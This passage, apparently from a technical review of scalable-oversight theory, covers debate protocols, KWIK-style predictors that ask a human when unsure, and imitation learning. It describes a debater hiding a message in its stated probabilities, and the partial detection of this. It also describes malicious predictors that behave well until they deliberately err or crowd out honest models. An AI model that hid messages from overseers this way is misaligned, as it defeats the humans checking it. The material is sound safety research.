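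4. A random draw from this distribution assigns each subclaim a truth value, and an agreed rule combines these values into a truth value for the current claim, 1 or 0. If Alice declared the probability too low, she receives this value minus Bob's earlier probability. If she declared it too high, she receives the reverse, and if she declared it about right, she receives nothing.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
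6. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one, and that verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in steps 4 and 6, so she gains on average only if she can tell whether his probabilities are too high or too low.

In the example, Bob first gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. Each is therefore true with probability 0.9, and all ten are true with probability 0, which agrees with his first estimate. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would be true with probability 0.35, and Alice would profit from the inconsistency. When Alice pursues one interval, it probably doesn't contain the factor, so Bob's 0.9 is too low by 0.1. If she splits that interval into ten again, his new probabilities are too low by only 0.01. She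 would have to know where the factor is to earn more than these shrinking amounts.

For any strategy of Alice's, the proof shows that there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. He needs more computation than she does, but only by a bounded amount. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities each time Alice can detect an error, and shows that these corrections must eventually stop. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find such a Bob in some other way. The bound on his extra computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in one split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

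### Arguments that depend on every step

The rules that protect Bob from a dishonest Alice can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct argument with a hundred steps, all of which must be true. A dishonest Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0. He then claims that exactly one of the steps is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his first estimate and gives each step a probability of 0.99, which is only 0.01 too low. Alice knows that he is wrong about the conclusion but can gain almost nothing by pursuing any single step.

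This Bob behaves exactly like the honest Bob in the example about primes. Because the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, it rejects both. This makes it less useful, but accepting false arguments would make it less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an extra condition, stability, only to guarantee that an honest Alice can win. An honest Bob can avoid losing on average even when Alice's argument violates that condition.

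A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. If the claim requires all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q. Splitting is much more stable when the claim depends only on a majority of the evidence. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

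In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. If she gives wrong answers, an honest Bob can push her average below this by an amount roughly proportional to the share of her answers that are wrong. Developers could therefore use her average reward to judge whether training had worked. The verdict in any single debate may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only averages.

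An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects the definition. Stability also limits the effect of Ĥ's errors if Ĥ replaces the person who gives the final verdict, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If each of Ĥ's verdicts is wrong with probability at most ε, then after d levels of combining, the top answer is wrong with probability at most ρᵈε.

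The stability requirement excludes more arguments in some subjects than in others. Much empirical and legal reasoning collects many pieces of uncertain evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument that combines many imprecise judgements and needs all of them to be right. Mathematical proofs, however, do need every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest, if problems can be separated cleanly into these parts.

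### How many debates, and how much reading

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and states an answer to each subclaim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the combined answer is to mistakes in the subanswers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last claim.

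Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that the majority should decide. If the majority is really against it, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of those if he picks from the 66 at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the result. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and he wins without checking any papers.

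The main theorem is that if Alice's top answer is wrong, each debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so about 300 debates catch her with 99% probability. A complete search over three levels, with 99 subclaims per claim, would have to check 970,299 final claims.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, the honest estimator's strategy depends on the prover's, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first.

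A second theorem limits any further improvement. If the final claims are all different and everyone can use human judgement only by asking questions, then Bob and the judge together need a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest. To do better, a protocol would need another assumption, perhaps some access to how the judgements come about. Classical proof systems do better when they can use the code of the computation they check, and nobody has the code of a person. Developers do have the weights of Ĥ, so this limit need not apply to a predicted computation. But a proof about those weights would only verify what Ĥ answers. (This last point is an inference; the paper discusses human judgement only.)

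The amount that a judge has to read is a separate cost. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript, to reach the correct verdict. Their main theorem is that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. (The class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length.)

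After an ordinary debate, Alice also does the judge's work by writing out every step of the calculation that would lead to the judge's verdict, as a circuit of simple logic gates. Bob points to a gate with a wrong output. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks the gate's output against its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. Letting the judge inspect bits at random hardly helps. If a question has n bits and every one can matter, the judge still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

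The paper estimates that the judge needs to read about 20 bits for a question of a million bits. That figure is log₂ n, but the actual number depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, the judge needs about 43 bits, which is still very few. This result concerns how much the judge must read, and it assumes debaters of unlimited power and a judge who follows known rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes with realistic debaters, or when the verdict depends on human value judgements.

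### What a correct debate can still convey

All these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else a judge might learn from the transcript. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. Many correct arguments would prove the bridge unsafe, and the debater can choose the ones that point towards maintenance, as well as their wording and order. The paper's formal results cover a narrower channel, the probabilities that Alice states in doubly-efficient debate.

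Suppose the correct probability at some step is 0.75. Alice states 0.7504 to signal that maintenance was to blame, or 0.7496 to signal that it was not, and she shifts her other estimates the same way. Each recorded reply is then very slightly more or less likely to be "yes", and someone who examines enough replies can work out her message.

Holland and colleagues prove that if the size of the shift, Δ, is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 0.013 of the probability that M outputs 1. They also prove that the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it is a substantial share of everything there was to learn. The second result assumes that no step is nearly certain, since Alice needs some room to shift her estimates.

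The size of the effect depends on what the judge sees. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.0004. With a shift of that size, Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after about six million steps, so a short debate conveys very little through the recorded replies. But when Bob aborts, the judge also sees the disputed probability, and Holland and colleagues show that someone who knows how Alice encodes the message can recover all of it from this one number. A judge who could read all the stated probabilities would therefore not need millions of steps.

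The proposed remedy gives Bob a second kind of challenge. He can object that Alice's estimates have leaned in one direction over the last W steps, even if each is within the tolerance. The judge then samples human replies for all W steps and adds up the signed deviations from the correct probability. A constant shift accumulates in this sum while random errors mostly cancel. An Alice who shifts her estimates by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

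The window has to cover 256 steps to catch shifts close to 1/(16d). With K = 1 and the paper's constants, a single challenge would require about 11 billion human replies, so in practice a predictor would have to supply them. The check also detects only consistent shifts in one direction. If Alice alternated between shifting up and shifting down in a pattern that the reader knew, her deviations would cancel in the sum and the message would still get through. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the transcript free of hidden information.

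## Predicting one person's answer, and asking when unsure

The guarantees for debate carry over to a predictor of human answers only if ε, the predictor's largest error on any question, is small. Ordinary training and testing control only the average error on questions like those in the training set.

A predictor can be accurate on average and still make a disastrous error. Suppose Ĥ answers 10,000 questions about contracts. On 9,999 of them, its total variation distance from the person is 0.001. On the last, it approves a clause that would bankrupt the company and that the person would certainly reject, so the distance is 1. The average distance is still only about 0.0011, and a developer who compares Ĥ with the person on 500 of these questions, picked at random, has a 95% chance of missing the bad one.

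The average is also a poor guide to questions unlike those in training, and a predictor can produce such questions itself when an odd answer leads to a follow-up that no person's answer would have prompted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a worst-case bound for imitators that act over T steps. If an imitator errs with probability e per step in situations the person encounters, its error when acting by itself can reach T²e. With e = 0.001 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.4, compared with 0.02 if mistakes never led to new situations.

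We can't expect any predictor to answer every possible question accurately. A more modest aim is a predictor that is accurate whenever it answers and asks the person whenever it might be wrong.

### Knowing what it knows

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning makes this aim precise. Questions arrive one at a time, and the learner either predicts the answer or abstains. It sees the true answer only when it abstains. With high probability over the whole run, every prediction must be within ε of the correct one, and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats this as the extreme case of a trade-off, in which a wrong prediction carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. An adversary may choose the questions and their order, so the guarantee does not depend on new questions resembling old ones.

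The simplest method, which Balsubramani (2015) calls enumeration in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, needs a finite list of candidate predictors. If all the remaining candidates give the same answer, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it asks the person and removes every candidate that was wrong. Each question removes at least one candidate, so n candidates lead to at most n − 1 questions.

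That count assumes the candidate predictors give definite answers. When they give probabilities instead, one human answer seldom rules any of them out, so the learner keeps a weight for each. Suppose three predictors, A, B and C, start with equal weights, and each states the probability that the person will say "yes". One of them is correct. When the person answers, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It drops any predictor whose weight falls below 0.01, and it asks the person whenever the remaining predictions differ by more than ε = 0.1.

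| Question | A | B | C | What happens | Weights afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | The system predicts 0.90 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | The person says "yes" | 0.49, 0.46, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | The person says "no" | 0.53, 0.47, dropped |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | The system predicts 0.95 | 0.53, 0.47, dropped |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | The person says "yes" | 0.96, 0.04, dropped |
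| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | The person says "no" | 1.00, dropped, dropped |

From then on, A answers alone. The person answered four questions instead of two because each answer was only evidence. A run of unusual answers could also cause the correct predictor to be dropped. With a starting weight of 1/3 and a cut-off of 0.01, that risk is at most 0.01 ÷ (1/3), or 3%, however long the process runs.

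Learning can take many more answers than in this example when the answers are random. If the learner starts with no candidates and must estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, the standard bound requires about 265 answers to that one question. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) proved in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* that Bayesian weighting works within KWIK when answers are random, with bounds that match the best known.

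All of this depends on one of the candidates being correct, because otherwise they could all agree on a wrong prediction. If A, B and C all gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a question to which the person would say "no", the system would predict 0.9 without asking, and the mistake would go undetected.

### The price of making no mistakes

The bound of n − 1 questions allows a lot of asking when n is large. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses and the person objects to one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. There are then 1,024 candidates, and on each clause one predicts an objection while the rest don't. A learner that must never be wrong has to keep asking until it finds the objection, which can take 1,023 questions. If it is allowed one mistake, it can approve every clause until somebody points out the bad one.

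Allowing a few mistakes generally reduces how often a predictor must abstain. Balsubramani reports a method that, for n candidates, makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × n^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million candidates, the limit falls from 999,999 abstentions with no mistakes to 2,000 with one and 300 with two. However, this version requires the true answer after every prediction, including those made without asking. A human predictor would therefore have to consult the person on every question, which would save no consultations. Allowing one mistake also doesn't help if that mistake is about the clause that bankrupts the company.

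A learner can handle some infinite sets of candidates easily. If a person's score for a neighbourhood were an exact weighted sum of 20 features, such as safety and price, the learner would need at most 20 answers. It could calculate each new score from earlier answers, or tell that it couldn't. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for models as complicated as those that predict human language, and even storing every candidate soon becomes impossible.

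*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* has the learner ask the person only about questions that come up naturally and on which predictors with good records disagree. Searching for the question on which the candidate predictors disagree most might save time, but a bad candidate could deliberately disagree about some strange question. The search would then show that question to the person, who might be harmed or misled by it. Using only naturally occurring questions prevents a bad candidate from creating such a question, though it could still behave well until a particular question comes up.

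But the predictors may disagree when nobody can pause to consult a person. The scheme partly addresses this with a weak search for disagreements on questions likely to come up soon. The search must not look inside the predictors or sift through huge numbers of possibilities, or bad predictors could again determine what the person reads.

### One human answer a day

A large system may meet thousands of disputed questions a day while a person has time for one. Christiano posed this as an open problem in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. It has these ingredients:

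- The system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, which come from a distribution that never changes. A person answers one question a day.
- A day is good if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. Otherwise it is bad.
- Some good predictor G exists. If another predictor's expected log loss for a day is within 1 bit of G's, all its predictions that day are acceptable. (A loss in bits uses logarithms to base 2.)
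- The system's own predictor, P, learns well. Over any sequence of training questions, its total loss exceeds G's by at most R = 10 bits.

The problem is to choose the daily question so that there are as few bad days as possible.

Choosing at random gives a simple bound. On a bad day, P's expected loss over all 100,000 questions exceeds G's by at least 1 bit, so a random question from that day carries an expected excess of at least 1/100,000 of a bit. P trains on that question. Since its total excess over all training questions cannot pass 10 bits, the number of bad days is at most about

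10 ÷ (1/100,000) = 1,000,000

or N × R in general. That is more than 2,700 years of bad days. Almost all the human answers go to questions on which P was already fine.

Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, or min{2ᴿ, N} in general, because of a worst case much like the contract with one bad clause. In this case, P is a mixture of 1,024 equally likely models of the person, which would produce an excess of 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The same questions come up every day. Each model predicts a surprising answer to one question, a different question for each model, and otherwise agrees with the rest. Only one model is right. P gives the person's one surprising answer a probability of 1/1,024, so every day is bad until somebody asks the person that question. Nothing identifies the question in advance, and each answer to a different question eliminates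 just one model.

If P keeps an explicit list of models, and at least one in a thousand is as good as G, a known method comes close to this floor. Each day the person answers the question on which the models disagree most, and there are at most 1,000 bad days. This method is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no such list. Christiano calls this kind of predictor opaque.

Having P itself name the questions it will answer badly would require measuring how much worse P does than G, and there is no G to compare with. P's loss is not a substitute, because a high loss may mean only that the person is unpredictable on that question, in which case G would have done no better. If the gap could be measured, P would learn quickly whenever it did answer the named questions badly. If it answered them well but would have answered some other question badly, it could learn that it had mispredicted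 its own performance, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

Christiano was willing to make strong assumptions to make progress, such as that G can predict which questions P will answer badly. He would have been happy with a bound of 2ᴿ, or any other bound that doesn't depend on N. With his numbers, 2ᴿ beats random choice only when R is below about 21, because it doubles with every extra bit. It is mainly useful when N is astronomically large.

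### The same problem in a tree

A consultation tree is such a case. In Christiano's harder version, each day has one prediction problem for every string of up to 100 binary digits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all. The system will never answer most of them, but a day can go badly because of how it would have answered one. With random choice, there could be 2.5 × 10³¹ bad days.

His example is the prime-counting question, where N(s) is the number of primes whose binary digits begin with s (not the number of questions, as above). A wrong answer deep in the tree can make the answer at the top wrong, and the 4-bit version shows why that is hard to notice. Suppose the predictor would answer 2 for N(110), although the right answer is 1. A person who receives the question N(11) asks the system for N(110) and N(111), gets 2 and 0, and answers 2. At the top, the person adds 1 and 2 and answers 3. Both of these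 answers match the predictor's output, so comparing them with it doesn't reveal the error.

The predictor's loss is therefore low on both questions, even though both answers are wrong. The only way to find the mistake is to ask the person N(110) directly. That is one question in 15 in the 4-bit tree, but in the 100-bit tree it may be one in 10³⁰. The system may never have visited it, because a predictor that can anticipate its own bad answer can use that answer without first producing it.

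Christiano found this version harder even to state well. He wrote that if it turns out to be impossible, that would be a real challenge to building a system from predictions of people who use the system.

### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen and colleagues gave up the limit of one human answer a day and in return could prove much more. Their imitator acts in a world that never resets, which earlier theory on imitation had not covered. The person's choices can be random and can depend on everything that has happened so far. The list of candidate models can be infinite, provided that somebody could number them, as with all computer programs. At each step the imitator does the following:

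1. It updates the weight of every model of the person, as in the example with A, B and C, using only the choices that the person actually made.
2. It keeps the top models. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number.
3. It gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
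4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the person.

Suppose three top models disagree about how a person will respond to a budget request:

| | Approve | Refuse | Empty the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Imitator, acting alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

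The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.70, so it asks the person with the remaining probability, 0.30. Including the cases where the person answers, the request succeeds with probability 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.84, close to the correct 0.80. Model 3 assigns probability 0.30 to the person emptying the account, but the other two models assign this probability zero, so it never happens.

As long as the correct model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to give an answer on its own than the person would be. If θ is the chance of asking, the overall probability of any answer is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the person always answered. These factors multiply over many steps, so a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps could raise the probability of a bad sequence of events by a factor of up to 2.7. The imitator's safety over a long run therefore depends on the disagreement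 among its models falling toward zero.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, an employee chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. There are 3¹², or about half a million, candidate models of the employee. A client leaves for good if the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. The correct model was one of the candidates, which nobody could guarantee with a real employee.

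### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares a world in which the person acts throughout with one in which the imitator does. An event's probability in the second world goes to zero as its probability in the first does. The paper also proves that the chance of asking goes to zero over time and that the correct model stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting weight.

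This deals with both weaknesses of average accuracy. The theorem covers rare events, however bad, and situations that the imitator's own actions bring about. But it requires that the world react to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

The guarantee is far too loose to use as a number. With θₜ for the chance of asking at step t and |A| for the number of possible answers, the bound on questions is

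expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

For the travel agency, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the imitator asked fewer than 500 questions. The bound on bad events is also weak. Even with only two possible answers, three equally weighted models, α = 0.01 and 100 steps, the paper's formula gives a bound below 1 only for events that the person would cause with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. However, the minimum rule excludes events that the person would never cause while the correct model is in the top set.

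Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The bound then grows with the fourth power of 1/w, and they don't know whether that rate can be improved. Choosing α also requires estimating w, and they have no general advice on how to do it. They concede that a real model class will often not contain a true model of the person.

### How many questions caution costs

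Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the comments, Christiano questioned the dependence on w and described a case in which even a perfectly predictable person has to answer every question.

Say there are 1,000 equally likely models, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions. On every decision, one model differs from the other 999. This outlier is wrong on all but one decision, where it is the correct model and the other 999 all give the same catastrophic answer. The imitator cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask on every one. The number of questions grows as 1/w. Cohen agreed and added that his own bound was worse.

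For a realistic model of a person, 1/w is too large to be a useful guide to the number of questions. If each extra bit in a program's description halves its starting weight, a model a trillion bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus a trillion. Cohen replied that the case was far-fetched. Early on, most wrong models make wrong predictions about ordinary things, and each observation can eliminate half of them or more. A trillion halvings is still a lot, but observations are easy to get at that stage. The correct model then remains, along with models that predict just as well until they deliberately err. He argued that the number of questions would then depend on the ratio of their weights, not on w.

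Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that uses this. Let b be the total weight of all models that might err deliberately. For a yes-or-no question, the algorithm adds up the weight of the surviving models on each side. If one side leads by more than b, or the other side has no support, it gives the leading answer. Otherwise it asks the person. The bad models cannot reverse a lead larger than b, so the answer is the one the harmless models would have given without them.

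While the surviving weight is much larger than b, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, and the person's answer removes about half the weight. Later, each question removes at least one model of weight c or more. The total is roughly

log₂(1/b) + b/c

If the correct model has a weight of one in a billion and the bad ones together have one in ten million, that is about 123 questions (23 + 100), compared with a billion in the worst case. Kosoy's sketch assumes that the designer knows b and c, that the person is predictable, and that asking is always safe.

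Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for predictable people, and expected something like (b/c)² for people whose answers vary. His main doubt was about the size of b/c, which is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, if the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than an effective bad one. He thought a difference of 100 bits out of a trillion would not be surprising. Cohen guessed that the bad model would take more bits, since it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

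The exchange left this unresolved, and nobody has measured such a ratio. Christiano raised two further practical problems. A system that runs every plausible model needs up to b/c times as much computation as a system that runs one. If many systems reach a disputed question at the same time, they may all stop and wait for people.

He also asked how many questions the method would need to ask to approximate HCH. The number seems to grow at least as fast as 1/η if the probability of a catastrophe must stay within a factor of 1 + η of the person's own. In a tree of many answers, η may have to be as small as one divided by the number of answers.

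### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Another line of work replaces the list of weighted models with a measure of similarity between situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's action at each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of these. If the chance is 99.99% at each of 10,000 steps, the overall chance is only 37%.

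In most online learning theory, the goal is an average regret that goes to zero, where regret is the shortfall compared with a good policy. An agent can meet that goal and still cause 1,000 disasters in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero, so that over a long enough run the agent's chance of survival comes as close as desired to the mentor's. The agent must also ask the mentor on a shrinking share of steps.

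They first show that this is impossible in general. For example, the possible situations might fall into 10,000 sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 450,000 wrong actions. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

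The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. There must also be what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, then using in x the action that the mentor would take in x′ must not add more risk than

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and follows its advice if the mentor has recommended the same action in some nearby situation. Otherwise it asks. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each one cheap. KWIK allows no mistakes above ε at all, whereas this agent can make some because none of them can be very costly.

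*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that want high reward as well as safety, in a world where actions have lasting effects. If one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, an agent that has tried neither and has no mentor cannot know which to open. The proof compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its situation cannot make up for it by acting as well as possible afterwards.

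If situations have n dimensions and the agent acts for T steps, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms:

total extra risk of catastrophe: T^(−1/(2n+2))

number of questions to the mentor: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

total loss of reward: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The last two, divided by T, shrink at the same rate as the first. That rate depends heavily on the dimension n. For a million steps, T^(−1/(2n+2)) is 0.03 with one dimension, 0.1 with two, 0.53 with ten and 0.93 with a hundred. With ten dimensions, halving this factor takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that initial training data could improve them considerably.

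Representing questions in ordinary language would need many dimensions, and a suitable measure of the distance between them is hard to find. "May the contractor start before the permit arrives?" and the same question with "after" differ by one word but can have opposite answers. Local generalization holds only if the measure puts them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the whole measure, but it must know exactly how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem. Their theorems also assume a mentor who always takes the same action in the same situation, so they don't cover a person like H, whose answers vary from day to day.

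## From one predicted answer to a tree of them

Even if Ĥ predicts each answer as well as the available evidence allows, problems can arise when a consultation tree combines thousands of them. The answers may be inconsistent with each other, because Ĥ predicts each one separately. Errors also add up over thousands of answers, even when the error rate is very small.

### Two answers that have to agree

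g(H) denotes any computation that puts questions to H and combines the replies, whether it adds the answers to two questions or runs a whole consultation tree. g(Ĥ) is the same computation with the predictor answering. The obvious approach of using g(Ĥ) to predict g(H) can fail even when Ĥ is as good as it can be. Jessica Taylor, who proposed treating separately predicted copies as clones, gave a small example of this failure.

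The computation asks H for two numbers, "a" and "b", and adds them. Either H answers 0 to the first question and 1 to the second, or H answers 1 and then 0. The predictor cannot tell which, and considers both equally likely. The sum is 1 in either case. But Ĥ answers each question with a separate coin flip, so g(Ĥ) gives

P(sum = 0) = 0.25, P(sum = 1) = 0.5, P(sum = 2) = 0.25

Suppose the person in charge of the transit project wants to spend a €10 million reserve either entirely on tunnels or entirely on stations. One question in the tree is how much to spend on tunnels, and another, in a different part of the tree, is how much to spend on stations. The person's two answers always add up to €10 million, but Ĥ's add up to €20 million a quarter of the time and to zero another quarter of the time.

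This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on total variation distance. If Ĥ were within ε of H on every question, a computation that uses n questions would be off by at most nε. Here Ĥ is at distance 0.5 from H on both questions, because H always gives the same answer and Ĥ gives it only half the time. No predictor could do better with the same information, so Taylor compared Ĥ with the best available prediction of H. By that standard, Ĥ's error on each question is zero.

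### What single questions cannot reveal

We might hope that a learner with several candidate predictors would discover the right correlations. Consider three candidates for the two questions above:

| Candidate | Probability that "a" is 1 | Probability that "b" is 1 | Probability that the sum is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are always opposite (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The answers are independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
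| The answers are always the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A KWIK learner, which asks the person only when its candidates disagree, would never ask either question, because all three candidates agree on each one. If it asked only one, every candidate would have the same log loss, so it has to ask the same person both questions to learn anything. If the answers are 0 and 1, the correct candidate gave that pair a probability of ½, the second gave it ¼, and the third gave it 0.

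Tests with pairs of questions can still miss correlations among larger groups. Suppose a person's answers to three yes-or-no questions always include an even number of yeses, and the four combinations that allow this are equally likely. A candidate that predicts three independent coin flips gives the right probabilities for each answer and each pair of answers, but it gives half its probability to combinations that never occur. The same error is possible with a thousand questions, and a test that leaves out even one of them can't detect it.

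Taylor concluded that longer tests require more resources and hardly help with large computations. She gave up on using candidates that might be malicious to predict g(H) for large g, because they have too many ways to alter the correlations undetected.

Researchers who simulate survey respondents have run into the same problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that if people who rate family as important also tend to value respect for authority, simulated people should too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares language models with simple statistical methods on a 68-item questionnaire. One simple method draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that item. Of the simple methods, it does best at matching the distribution of single answers and worst at matching the correlations between answers.

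Language models don't reliably get the correlations right either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that neither describing a persona in the prompt nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated, which is the opposite of the problem with independent guesses. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains one model to estimate how often each answer occurs and another to estimate which answers occur together. This helps, but the results still don't fully match real respondents. These studies concern correlations across a population, whereas a tree needs one person's answers to fit together. But a predictor that is unsure which kind of person it is predicting faces much the same task.

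### When clones are good enough

Taylor concluded that g(Ĥ) predicts HCH poorly but is a useful computation in its own right. Each call to Ĥ consults someone who could be H, given the predictor's information. One clone of Hugh may trust a contractor whom another distrusts, but this does no harm unless a later step relies on their agreement.

The clones' personalities don't affect the answers in the prime-counting tree. A clone who trusts the contractor and a clone who doesn't both find that 13 is prime, so they can work together as well as exact copies could. The same is true for other questions whose answers don't depend on who is answering.

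Choosing a house is different, because the judgements depend on what the buyer cares about. Suppose the predictor thinks three rankings of neighbourhoods A, B and C are equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. A single clone would compare all three consistently. But if a different clone makes each comparison, there is a one-in-three chance that the results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The tree's choice then depends on which pair it compared first.

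Putting more information in the questions can avoid much of this. If the question about stations mentions that tunnels have already received €10 million, Ĥ will answer that stations should get nothing. One clone could also decide how much quiet matters relative to price, and every later question could include that decision. But this makes the questions longer, makes some wait for others, and requires somebody to notice in advance which answers have to fit together. Exact copies of a person with stable preferences would agree about quiet and price without anyone writing it down.

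Taylor later doubted the premise that Ĥ would be within ε of a good prediction on every question. She had derived it from KWIK learning, assuming that one candidate was correct. One doubt was about how many human answers this would take. Another was that the argument needs candidates that make the best possible use of their evidence, which nothing with limited computing power can do.

A malicious candidate could then concentrate its computing power on the questions that determine which candidates survive. Suppose the malicious candidate gives the person's actual answers to those questions a probability of 0.99, while an honest candidate gives them 0.8. If both start with equal weight, the honest candidate's weight falls below 0.01 after 22 answers. A learner that drops candidates below 0.01 would then drop the honest one, even if it was much better on every other question. Taylor did not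 know what kind of analysis could restore the premise. The calculations below assume a small error rate.

### How errors add up

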